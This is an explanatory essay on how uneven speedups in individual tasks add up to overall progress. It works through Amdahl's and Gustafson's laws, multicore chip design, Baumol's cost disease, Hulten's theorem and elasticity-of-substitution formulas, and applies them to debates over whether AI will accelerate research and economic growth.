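# Bottlenecks and Compounding Progress: When Uneven Local Speedups Raise the Overall Pace of Technological Change

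## The argument and the terms it uses

The bottleneck argument concerns how progress in single tasks adds up to progress in a whole process, firm or economy. Its premise is that most useful work combines several tasks, all of them necessary, and that technology improves them at very different rates. A bottleneck, which economists also call a weak link, is a necessary task whose slow improvement limits the output of the whole. Engineers know the argument as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made a version of it in 1967. Economists use their own versions to explain why great progress in one industry can raise national income so little. Since 2025 the argument has been central to a dispute over how far artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up research and economic growth.

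### A hundred-million-fold improvement and 2 percent growth

Computing is the usual example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, both before and after computers arrived. A 100-million-fold rise over 54 years is growth of about 40 percent a year, while growth of 2 percent a year over the same period almost triples income. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing was about to become. Their first guess would probably not have been another half-century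 of 2 percent growth.

The line is not perfectly smooth. US output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), and then the burst faded. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1.9 percent for 2025. So computers probably did raise productivity growth, but only briefly and by a small amount compared with the fall in their price.

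Bottlenecks are one explanation for steady 2 percent growth. In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones: AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones offered another, which is that new ideas keep getting harder to find. On this account, electricity, antibiotics and semiconductors each kept growth from slowing, and without the computer growth would have slowed. He added that new technologies take decades to spread because firms have to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. Nobody can tell from the growth rate alone how much each explanation contributes.

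### One premise, two conclusions

Suppose one person does a job in ten necessary steps of an hour each, and a new tool makes nine of the steps instant. The local speedup, meaning how many times faster a single task has become, is infinite for those nine steps. The overall speedup, meaning how many times faster the whole job has become, is ten, because the remaining step still takes an hour. Further improvements to the other nine steps can't shorten the job, so the argument's first conclusion is that unimproved tasks limit the overall speedup.

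Now suppose somebody cuts the last step from an hour to six minutes. The other nine steps are already instant, so the whole job also takes six minutes, and a working day yields ten times as much as before. Had the same improvement come first, while the other nine steps were still slow, it would have cut the job from ten hours to nine hours and six minutes and raised output by about 10 percent. The same improvement matters more when the rest of the job takes less time. If the last step becomes instant too, the job takes no time and the cap disappears. This leads to the second conclusion, that clearing the last slow tasks makes the overall pace jump.

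Both conclusions are neater in this example than in practice. The example assumes that nine of the ten hours become instant. If they became a hundred times faster instead, they would still take about five and a half minutes. Removing the tenth hour would then speed up the job by a further factor of about twelve, and the new bottleneck would be among the nine. The jump can only be as large as the progress that the slow step had been holding back. The slow step may also grow. AI can produce plausible errors, and Social Europe argues that the time people spend checking its output offsets part, sometimes all, of the time they save in producing it. If instant drafting adds half an hour of checking to the remaining hour, the overall speedup drops from ten to less than seven.

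The gain from speeding up some tasks also depends on whether the freed effort can be used elsewhere. When one person does all ten steps, time saved on nine of them goes into the next job. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy explains that a production line works differently. If each worker knows only one task, speeding up most of them does not raise output, because the line still moves at the pace of the slowest. Output can rise if the idle workers retrain. In Clancy's example, machines take over half the tasks needed for innovation, the displaced people move to the other half, and the work takes half as long.

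Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks exist but argued that even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks, it could raise output ten- or a hundredfold, because digital workers multiply quickly and people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Growth would then probably still be explosive, provided that automation took decades and not a century. He conceded a longer wait only if AI proved very hard to substitute for human labour. In that case, the slowest tasks would hold growth back for a time, and automating the last of them would bring a sudden spurt as the economy benefited from productivity gains already made elsewhere. He also argued that high prices for the slow tasks would draw investors towards automating them. Clancy replied that this incentive is not new. Over the past century, wages and research spending have risen together and machines have taken over one job after another,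 but the growth rate has stayed the same. Besiroglu put the odds of "explosive" growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade, at 65 percent, and Clancy put them at 10 to 20 percent. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how many tasks will resist automation, and whether the rest will be automated within a few decades or over a century.

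*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches both conclusions with a formal model. In its simulations, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because people still perform some of the necessary tasks and people improve slowly. Growth explodes only in a scenario where the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and even then only once machines take over the last weak links.

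### Where the argument comes from

Amdahl, who worked at IBM, was defending a product strategy in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). Some computer designers held that single processors had reached their limits and that the future lay in connecting many of them. Amdahl replied that for about ten years, some 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs had been for "data management housekeeping". This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a specialised installation might halve the overhead, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the overhead alone would limit any machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. (An overhead of 20 percent gives a ceiling of five, and one of 13 percent gives a ceiling of seven and a half.) The paper contains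 no formula, and the equation now named after him came later.

Amdahl did not think bottlenecks were permanent, though people who cite him tend to leave this out. He wrote that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another in the sequential computer, even though at any given moment it was hard to see how they would clear the next, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

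In the same year, the economist William Baumol published a paper on unbalanced growth. He divided the economy into industries where productivity rises steadily and industries where it can hardly rise, such as teaching or live performance, and argued that the stagnant ones absorb a growing share of the workforce. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones puts it more briefly, saying that growth is constrained by whatever is essential but hard to improve.

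Eliyahu Goldratt brought a similar idea to factory management in the 1980s, calling it the "theory of constraints". He advised managers to find the one stage that limits the plant, run it at full capacity, fit everything else around it, then widen it and look for the next. Amdahl's ceiling applies when the share of slow work is fixed, but in Goldratt's factory the constraint keeps moving because managers keep widening whichever stage is the current limit.

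The same issues have come up again in the debate about AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, begin by quoting the optimistic case that automated AI engineers would themselves solve every remaining bottleneck. Liang (2026), by contrast, treats human judgement as the part of AI-assisted work that adding machines cannot speed up, in explicit analogy with Amdahl. Liang's stylised model assumes that this part exists; its size in real work has yet to be measured. The essay *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* gives that share the same central place in professional work, because if a quarter of a job stays as it is, no tool can make the job more than four times faster. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to this issue, since economists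 regard weak links as a serious constraint on growth.

### Terms for a whole economy

In an economy, unlike a job with ten fixed steps, people can often get around a shortage by using more of something else. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a 1 percent change in their relative price. A bakery can easily replace butter with margarine, so the elasticity between them is high, but it cannot replace bakers with flour. When the elasticity is below one, scarce inputs become bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti show that if such an economy had infinite amounts of every task except one, its output would equal the amount of that one task. With an elasticity of one half and ten equal tasks, their formula gives a tenfold rise in output when nine of the tasks become unlimited, the same answer as in the ten-hour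 job.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it as their main measure of technological progress. They calculate its growth as a remainder, so if output grows by 3 percent while labour and capital, weighted by their shares of income, grow by 2 percent, total factor productivity has risen by about 1 percent. Output per hour, by contrast, also rises when firms buy their workers more machines.

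A level effect is a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect is a lasting rise in its yearly growth rate. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about a fifth of the US and British economies, and puts the gain in total output at 20 percent. The gain is smaller in the ten-hour job, where halving two of the ten hours leaves nine and raises output by 11 percent. The larger figure requires that people have a use for twice as much output from the three sectors. If the economy goes back to growing at 2 percent after the 20 percent gain, the gain is a level effect. A growth effect that permanently lifts the rate from 2 to 3 percent takes almost nineteen years to match that gain, but after fifty years it leaves people 63 percent richer than they would otherwise have been. The two effects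 are easy to confuse over a short period, because a 20 percent gain that takes ten years to arrive adds nearly two percentage points to annual growth during that time.

Lumpy progress comes in large, irregular steps in particular tasks, with little change elsewhere. In compounding progress, each gain enlarges or speeds up the next, so the level grows by at least a steady percentage. Many lumps in different places can add up to smooth compounding growth. The American record looks rather like this, since electric light, antibiotics and the transistor came at odd intervals while income rose at 2 percent a year throughout. Clancy sketches how this could happen. Machines take over 1 percent of the tasks in innovation each year, and the people they displace move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks needs 1 percent more hours every year because innovation keeps getting harder. The two changes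 cancel out, so growth holds steady even if each step of automation looks dramatic to the people it displaces.

### Three questions that people run together

A report that AI has made somebody "twenty times faster" may mean that a task got faster, that the whole process did, or that the gain helps to produce the next one. Jones said at the San Francisco Fed that OpenAI's o1 Pro model had correctly solved in five minutes a mathematical problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. That is a local speedup of about 24 times on one problem, and Jones said he had been a little lucky, since the model does make mistakes. It doesn't show how much faster he now produces research, because he must still choose the problems and check the answers. If such algebra had taken up a fifth of his working time, making it instant would speed up his research by a quarter.

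Faster research may or may not lead to further speedups. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a threshold in the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. The company meets it when its AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from her reading of METR's investigation she thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Her subtitle adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That depends on the acceleration compounding, with the doubled pace yielding tools that raise the pace again and again. Bottlenecks inside research could prevent this. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological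 singularity* covers one of them, the limit on how much of the work can run in parallel.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), doubts the acceleration itself and lists other readings of it, such as a one-time jump or distorted metrics. He also argues that even real and accelerating gains would have modest near-term effects on society if they came mostly in mathematics and coding, since AI is not yet improving most other jobs by much. Whether a speedup is local or overall depends on the system being considered. A doubling of Anthropic's research pace is an overall speedup for Anthropic but a local one for the world economy, in which AI research is a small industry.

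## What unequal speedups do to a process made of stages

The ten-hour job was easy to work out because nine of its steps became instant and the tenth did not change. In most real processes, the stages have different lengths and improve by different amounts. The same reasoning applies to them, and it requires only each stage's share of the original time and its local speedup.

### Amdahl's formula and its ceiling

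A stage that took 20 percent of the time and becomes ten times faster now takes 2 percent of the original time. In general, a stage with time share w and local speedup s afterwards takes w/s of the original time. Adding these up over all the stages gives the new time as a fraction of the old, and the overall speedup is one divided by that sum:

overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

Textbooks usually give Amdahl's law for two stages, one improved and one unimproved. In the blog post *Amdahl's Law* (2005), a Microsoft engineer writes the new time as a weighted average and admits that the law at first looked "very unprofound". The mathematics is simple, but the numbers it produces can be surprising.

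Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) describes an office process that takes 100 hours. Drafting takes 20 hours, and data entry, checking, correction and approval take the other 80. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, drafting falls to two hours and the whole process to 82, an overall speedup of 1.22. Even instant drafting would leave 80 hours, for a speedup of 1.25.

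Let p be the share of the original time that people can speed up. As the local speedup grows without limit, the time for that part approaches zero and only the share 1 − p remains, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). For example, a program that can run only half its work in parallel can never become more than twice as fast, however many processors it uses, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's.

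Most of the available gain comes from the first increases in local speed. If p is 90 percent, a tenfold local speedup makes the whole process 5.3 times faster, a hundredfold speedup makes it 9.2 times faster, and a thousandfold speedup makes it 9.9 times faster, just under the ceiling of ten. Amdahl concluded that computer designers would waste their work on parallel speed unless they improved sequential speed by nearly as much.

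The ceiling is also very sensitive to p when p is close to one. It is 50 if people can speed up 98 percent of the work, 100 if they can speed up 99 percent, and 1,000 if they can speed up 99.9 percent. So anyone who predicts a very large overall speedup has to know precisely what small share of the work can't be sped up. Overlooking one percent of the work that can't be sped up barely affects a forecast of a twofold gain, but correcting that mistake can halve a forecast of a hundredfold gain.

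### Why the time shares change after every gain

Once drafting is ten times faster, it takes two of the 82 hours, or 2.4 percent of the time. A second tenfold improvement would save another 1.8 hours and speed up the process by about 2 percent, compared with 22 percent for the first. Someone who assumed that drafting still took 20 percent of the time would wrongly predict another 22 percent.

Meanwhile, the stages that nobody has improved take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose that checking accounts for 30 of the other 80 hours. Doubling its speed always saves 15 hours, but this makes the process 18 percent faster when the total is 100 hours and 22 percent faster once the improvement in drafting has cut the total to 82. According to Infobae, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same point in February 2026 while discussing the future of computer services, saying that the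 components that have not yet sped up become the limiting factor.

An analyst can keep the original shares and use each stage's total speedup since the start, or update the shares and use only the latest gain. Both methods give an overall speedup of 1.49 for the two improvements together. Combining the original shares with the latest gains is a mistake.

For small changes, the growth rate of the whole process is the average of the stages' growth rates, weighted by each stage's current share of the total time. Checking takes about 37 percent of the 82 hours, so if it gets 10 percent faster in a year and nothing else changes, the process gets about 3.7 percent faster. A stage that improves quickly counts for less and less in this average because its share of the time shrinks.

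This can slow overall growth even when no stage's growth slows. If a process has two stages of equal length, and one doubles in speed every year while the other gets 2 percent faster, the whole process speeds up by 35 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the fifth, and just over 2 percent in the tenth. By then the fast stage has become a thousand times faster and takes about a thousandth of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again barely shortens the process.

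### Which average to use

When the stages of a process speed up by different amounts, the average speedup can differ tenfold depending on which kind of average is used. Suppose four stages take an hour each and become 100, 10, 2 and 1 times faster. They now take 36 seconds, six minutes, half an hour and an hour. The total falls from 240 minutes to just under 97, an overall speedup of about 2.5, while the arithmetic mean of the four speedups is about 28.

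That figure is the harmonic mean of the four speedups, which is the number of stages divided by the sum of one over each speedup. The arithmetic mean is 28. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 6.7. The table shows how each mean changes with further improvements.

| Local speedups of four equal stages | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean (speedup of the process) |
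|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 2, 1 | 28.3 | 6.7 | 2.48 |
| 1,000, 10, 2, 1 | 253.3 | 11.9 | 2.50 |
| 100, 10, 2, 2 | 28.5 | 8.0 | 3.60 |

Another tenfold gain in the fastest stage raises the arithmetic mean ninefold and the speed of the process by less than 1 percent. Doubling the speed of the slowest stage barely moves the arithmetic mean but makes the process 45 percent faster. Anyone who judges progress by the most impressive local speedups is therefore likely to be wrong about both the level of the overall speedup and what would raise it. (The geometric mean has a use in economics, where it fits a particular assumption about how easily people can substitute one task's output for another's.)

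Using the harmonic mean assumes that people who save time on one stage can spend it on the others. On Clancy's production line, each item in this example would get through sooner, but output would not rise, because one of the four stages is no faster than before.

The arithmetic mean gives the right answer if it weights each stage by its share of the time after the change. In the example those shares are 0.6, 6, 31 and 62 percent, and the weighted mean is again 2.5. This matters for anyone who asks workers how much AI has helped them. Suppose AI makes certain tasks ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. If those tasks used to fill half the working day, the overall speedup is 1.8. If they fill half the working day now, it is 5.5. Somebody who says "half my work goes ten times faster" could mean either. The larger figure also needs careful interpretation, because it compares the time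 today's work takes with the time the same work would have taken before, and at the old speed the person might never have attempted so much of it.

All of these averages measure only time, not errors. Unlike times, which add up across stages, chances of success multiply. Infobae illustrates this with the "O-ring theory" that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If each of five steps goes right 90 percent of the time, the final result is right 59 percent of the time. Raising one step to 99 percent increases that to 65 percent. But if four steps reach 99 percent and the fifth falls to 60 percent because the extra volume overwhelms the people checking it, the final result is right only 57.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than at the start.

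How much this matters depends on whether the firm catches the faulty results. If it does and starts again, the drop from 59 to 57.6 percent adds only about 2.5 percent to the average time per good result, so a process that has become twice as fast keeps nearly all of its gain. If faulty results go out undetected, as the seals did on Challenger, the speedup may be worth much less than the time saved.

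### How steady local steps produce accelerating growth

Suppose a process has ten equal stages and engineers improve one of them each year. The table compares two versions, one in which each improved stage becomes instant and one in which it becomes 20 times faster.

| Year | Overall speedup, instant stages | Growth in the year | Overall speedup, 20-fold stages | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
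| 1 | 1.11 | 11.1% | 1.10 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 1.23 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 14.3% | 1.40 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 1.67 | 16.7% | 1.61 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 20.0% | 1.90 | 18.1% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 25.0% | 2.33 | 22.1% |
| 7 | 3.33 | 33.3% | 2.99 | 28.4% |
| 8 | 5.00 | 50.0% | 4.17 | 39.6% |
| 9 | 10.00 | 100.0% | 6.90 | 65.5% |
| 10 | no limit | – | 20.00 | 190.0% |

The engineers never work any faster. In the instant version, if the job took ten hours at the start, they remove one hour every year. That hour is a tenth of the job in the first year and half of what remains in the ninth. They double the speed of the process in the first five years and make it another five times faster in the next four.

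So accelerating overall growth is not by itself evidence that innovation has accelerated, or that each improvement helps produce the next. Here, growth accelerates even though every gain is independent of the others. It is just as easy to underestimate the improvements in the early years, when a whole stage becomes instant every year but the process gets only 11 or 12 percent faster, because those improvements make the later jump possible.

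In the 20-fold version, improving the last stage nearly triples the speed of the process, from 6.9 to 20 times the original. Growth then stops because every stage has been improved. Each stage now takes three minutes, and the whole job takes half an hour. If the engineers started a second round of 20-fold improvements, growth would drop back to 10.5 percent and climb again over the next ten years.

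Growth in the 20-fold version averages 35 percent a year over the ten years. If every stage had become 35 percent faster every year, the process would also have ended up 20 times faster, but without any acceleration. It would have been ahead until the end, too. After nine years it would have been almost 15 times faster than at the start, compared with 6.9 times in the 20-fold version. The uneven order delays most of the gain until the end, which is why growth appears to take off, but it doesn't increase the final speedup.

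The example also assumes that the tenth stage takes no longer to improve than the first. People often improve the easiest stages first, so the last may well be the hardest. If it took ten years to improve, the process would stay at 6.9 times its original speed for almost all of that time and then jump to 20. Before the jump, an observer could not tell from the overall speed whether it was one year away or fifty.

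### When growth is exponential

The overall speedup of the ten-stage process grows faster than exponentially until no slow stages remain. In the instant version, the speedup after t years is 10/(10 − t), which rises without limit as t approaches ten.

Overall speed is one divided by the remaining time, so it grows by a constant percentage a year only if the remaining time shrinks by a constant percentage a year. When improved work becomes instant, the remaining time is just the unimproved share. For speed to grow 10 percent a year, that share must then shrink by 9.1 percent of its current size each year. In a ten-hour job, engineers would have to make about 55 minutes of the original work instant in the first year but only 23 minutes in the tenth.

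Engineers can therefore clear less of the original work each year and still sustain exponential growth. If they clear the same amount each year, growth accelerates. If the amount shrinks proportionally faster than the remaining work, growth slows and may stop well before they clear everything. Suppose they clear one hour in the first year, half an hour in the second, a quarter of an hour in the third, and so on. They will always have cleared less than two hours in total, so the overall speedup will stay below 1.25.

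Clearing bottlenecks thus leads to acceleration or stagnation depending on how quickly the remaining tasks get harder. Amdahl's formula takes the speedups as given, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. It does show that the gains from partial improvements eventually run out too. A 20-fold speedup leaves a twentieth of the original time, and the process can get faster beyond that point only if people improve the same stages again or remove them.

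An infinite overall speedup is impossible in practice because starting a job and delivering the result take time, even if the formula leaves that time out. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico found this in the 1980s on a computer with 1,024 processors. Loading all the processors, doing a single operation and sending back the answer took about two seconds. A job that took two minutes on one processor could therefore never run more than about 60 times faster on the large machine.

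### Gustafson's reply

Those engineers nevertheless produced the best-known challenge to Amdahl's law. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three scientific programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on the 1,024 processors as on one. He put the serial share of the work, which only one processor at a time could do, at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. For shares that size, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

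Gustafson pointed out that the formula assumes the job stays the same size. Scientists who get a more powerful computer usually run a larger simulation, with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. Loading the program and other serial work take roughly the same time however large the simulation is, so the serial share shrinks as the simulation grows.

His alternative formula starts from the time a job takes on the parallel machine, where s′ is the serial share of that time and N is the number of processors. A single processor would take the same time on the serial part but N times as long on the rest, so the speedup is s′ + (1 − s′)N. With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 1 percent, the speedup is 1,014. Amdahl's formula gives 91 if the serial share is 1 percent of the time on a single processor.

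*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the formulas look contradictory only because they define the serial percentage differently. Amdahl weights the stages by their shares of the time before the speedup, and Gustafson by their shares afterwards. This is the difference between the harmonic and the arithmetic mean in the four-stage example. Both formulas give the same answer for the same job. For example, a job with two serial hours and 98 parallel hours takes about two hours and six minutes on 1,024 processors. The serial share of the time rises from 2 percent to 95 percent, and both formulas give a speedup of 48.

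According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers reported a "breakthrough in supercomputing", and the coverage, including an article in *Science*, suggested that Amdahl's law had been wrong all along. The Sandia team's measurements show why it had not. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) reports speedups of 502 to 637 when the team kept the problem the same size. The speedups reached 1,009 to 1,020 only when the team enlarged the problem in proportion to the number of processors.

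One of the programs simulated waves moving across a grid. On a grid of 192 by 192 points, a single processor took 12,780 seconds (about three and a half hours), and the full machine took 20 seconds. The team then gave each processor its own patch of 192 by 192 points, making the whole grid 1,024 times as large. This job took 12,824 seconds. A single processor did not have enough memory to run it, so the team calculated the speedup of 1,020 from the time the processors spent communicating and waiting.

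The enlarged simulation used a thousand times as much computation, but it was not a thousand times as good. Its grid points were 32 times closer together in each direction, which required shorter time steps. Since the team kept the number of steps the same, the simulation covered only a thirty-second of the original period. Covering the whole period at that resolution would have taken almost five days. In three and a half hours, the machine could have followed the waves for the whole period on a grid about ten times finer than the original, assuming nearly perfect efficiency. Gustafson's formula measures how much more computation people get for the same wait, not how much that computation is worth to them.

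The Sandia results also weaken Amdahl's case even when the problem stays the same size. A speedup of 500 or more on a fixed problem requires a serial share of no more than about a tenth of a percent, and the team worked hard to get it that low. Sending a program to 512 processors one after another took 61 seconds. Having each processor that had a copy pass it on to others cut the time to 1.3 seconds. In a fluid simulation, reorganising the data cut message exchanges between neighbouring processors from more than 400 per time step to 48.

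Amdahl had doubted that anyone could shrink the sequential housekeeping by nearly this much. The comparison is not exact, because he was describing the ordinary computing work of the 1960s and the Sandia team chose three programs that suited parallel machines. Still, work that looks inherently sequential can be sequential only because nobody has had much reason to reorganise it.

Outside computing, Gustafson's reply works only if people want a larger output and the slow stage does not grow along with it. Many processes fail the second condition. For example, a firm that drafts ten times as many documents also has ten times as many to check. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* models such work. It assumes that a fixed fraction of the decisions in any task are new to the AI and need human judgement, and that the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the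 task, so a task ten times as large takes about ten times as much human effort. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless the share of new decisions falls to zero. If real work is like this, enlarging the job does not get around Amdahl's ceiling.

### Multicore chips

Computer designers ran into this limit again in the mid-2000s, when single processors became much harder to speed up and manufacturers began to put several of them, called cores, on one chip. In 2008 the computer scientists Hill and Marty asked in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* how a designer should divide up such a chip. In their model, the chip's resources come in units, each enough for one basic core, and the designer can merge several units into a larger core that runs sequential work faster. Merging has diminishing returns, so a core built from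 four units is only twice as fast as a basic one.

The table gives their upper limits on speedup over a single basic core, for a program that can run 99 percent of its work in parallel.

| Units on the chip | Basic cores only | Equal cores of the best size | One large core and many basic ones | Cores that can merge and split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 | under 16 |
| 64 | 39 | 39 | 49 | under 60 |
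| 256 | 72 | 80 | 166 | under 223 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 161 | 531 | under 782 |

With 1,024 units, the best design with one large core uses almost a quarter of them for that core, which runs the sequential 1 percent of the program about 15 times faster than a basic core would. This considerably reduces the chip's parallel capacity, but the overall speedup still rises from 91 to 531. A hypothetical chip that could merge all its cores for sequential work and split them for parallel work would be faster still.

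These designs exceed the usual speedup limit of 100 for such a program by speeding up its sequential part, whose speed is held fixed when that limit is calculated. Amdahl's formula still holds in every column, and none of the designs reaches a speedup of 1,024. Hill and Marty concluded that designers needed both more parallelism in programs and faster sequential cores.

Amdahl would have agreed about sequential speed, but he had expected it to be cheap. In 1967 he relied on statistics in which a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single system would quadruple its performance. He estimated that joining two processors took 2.2 times the hardware and gave only 1.8 times the performance. By the time of multicore chips the advantage had reversed, because each further gain in the speed of a single core cost more than the last. *Retrospective on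 Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) estimated that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if their performance had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

Any firm that can move people and money from its faster stages to its slowest one faces a trade-off like the one on a chip. Its gain depends on how much the added people and money can speed up the slowest stage.

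## How economists add up unequal progress across tasks and industries

In a whole economy, workers move between industries in response to wages rather than a manager's decisions, and buyers change what they spend money on as prices change. Amdahl's formula allows for the movement of workers, since it lets people spend the time they save at one stage on the others. It leaves out the changes in spending because it assumes that people need the output of every stage in fixed proportions.

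### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided activities by the role labour plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching and live music, the hours of work are much of what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of the players' combined time, and few listeners would want the players to spend less.

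Suppose 50 people work in factories and 50 in schools, all for the same wage. Factory workers double their hourly output every 20 years, while teachers give as many lessons as before. After the first doubling, a factory product takes half as much labour to make and a lesson takes the same amount, so a lesson costs twice as many factory products as it did. This happens because schools have to match factory wages to keep their teachers, not because the teachers have become worse at their jobs.

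If buyers still want lessons and factory products in the same proportion, workers have to move from factories to schools. After the first doubling, 67 of the 100 workers teach and the economy produces a third more of both. The second doubling raises output by 20 percent, the third by 11 percent and the fourth by 6 percent, and by then 94 of the 100 workers teach. Growth has fallen from about 1.4 percent a year to 0.3 percent, although the factories are improving as fast as ever. Output can never double, because even if all 100 people taught, there would be only twice as many lessons. Amdahl's formula gives the same ceiling for a job in which half the time goes to a stage nobody can speed up.

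Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The name is a little misleading, since people in the example get more lessons and more factory products every decade. Baumol was mainly interested in city governments, which kept running short of money because many of their services improve slowly.

If buyers instead keep spending half their money on lessons and half on factory goods, no workers need to move. The number of lessons stays the same, factory output doubles every 20 years, and overall growth does not slow. Baumol expected something like this for activities that people can do without. His examples included stately homes, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes, which had already become luxuries or almost disappeared. So the cost disease slows growth only where the elasticity of substitution is below one, meaning that buyers resist cutting back on what has become relatively expensive.

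### Hulten's theorem and why it fails for large gains

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total factor productivity by the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP, a 1 percent gain there raises total factor productivity by 0.04 percent.

The reason is that an industry that becomes 1 percent more productive can make the same output with 1 percent fewer inputs. Those inputs cost about 1 percent of its sales, and in an efficient economy they would produce as much value elsewhere. The theorem uses sales rather than just the industry's own contribution to GDP because industries supply each other. A gain in milling, for example, makes both flour and bread cheaper. Total sales therefore exceed GDP, and a 1 percent gain in every industry raises total output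 by more than 1 percent.

Hulten's theorem can be used without knowing any elasticities, but it is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity with the supermarket chain Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives the same loss for the same fall in productivity at either. But most people would expect a collapse in electricity supply to do more damage than a collapse at Walmart.

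An industry's sales share changes as its productivity gain or loss grows, and Baqaee and Farhi prove that the first correction to Hulten's theorem depends on this change. If customers can't easily replace what an industry makes, they spend a larger share of their income on it when the industry becomes less productive and a smaller share when it becomes more productive. Losses then reduce total output more than the theorem implies, and gains raise it less. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output, and the corrected estimate is 0.61 percent.

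If the elasticity is one, an industry with a 2 percent share keeps that share as it becomes more productive, so each further 1 percent of improvement raises output by the same 0.02 percent. A tenfold improvement therefore multiplies output by 10 to the power 0.02, a rise of 4.7 percent. Under Amdahl's assumptions, the industry's share shrinks as it improves, so a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 1 / (0.98 + 0.002), a rise of 1.8 percent.

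The difference between the two methods grows with the size of the improvement. For a 10 percent improvement, they give 0.19 and 0.18 percent, a difference too small to detect statistically. For a hundredfold improvement, they give 9.6 and 2.0 percent. Beyond that, the first figure rises without limit, while the second is already close to its ceiling. Data on small yearly improvements therefore can't show the effect of a very large one unless they also show how the industry's share responds.

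The same mechanism produces the cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the shift of spending towards industries with slow productivity growth took 20 percentage points off the cumulative growth of US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014, or at most about 0.3 points a year.

### The elasticity formula and its ceilings

Economists usually describe substitution with a constant-elasticity production function. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, w each task's original share of total cost, and y the amount of the task that gets done, relative to the starting amount. Then, relative to its starting level,

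output = (w₁y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wₙyₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is a kind of average. When σ is one half, both exponents are −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the amounts. As σ approaches one, output approaches their geometric mean. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smallest amount, as on Clancy's production line.

This version takes the amounts as given. If labour is the only input and workers can move freely between tasks, Baqaee and Farhi's equations give a formula in terms of the local speedups, s:

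overall speedup = (w₁s₁^(σ−1) + w₂s₂^(σ−1) + … + wₙsₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to zero turns this formula into one divided by the sum of w/s, which is Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law therefore describes an economy where people need every task in fixed proportions and workers can move freely between tasks. Setting σ to one gives the geometric mean, and setting it to two gives the arithmetic mean. For the four equal stages that became 100, 10, 2 and 1 times faster, setting σ to one half gives an overall speedup of 3.5, between the harmonic mean of 2.5 and the geometric mean of 6.7. Anyone who uses the arithmetic mean is in effect assuming that people can very easily replace slow tasks with fast ones.

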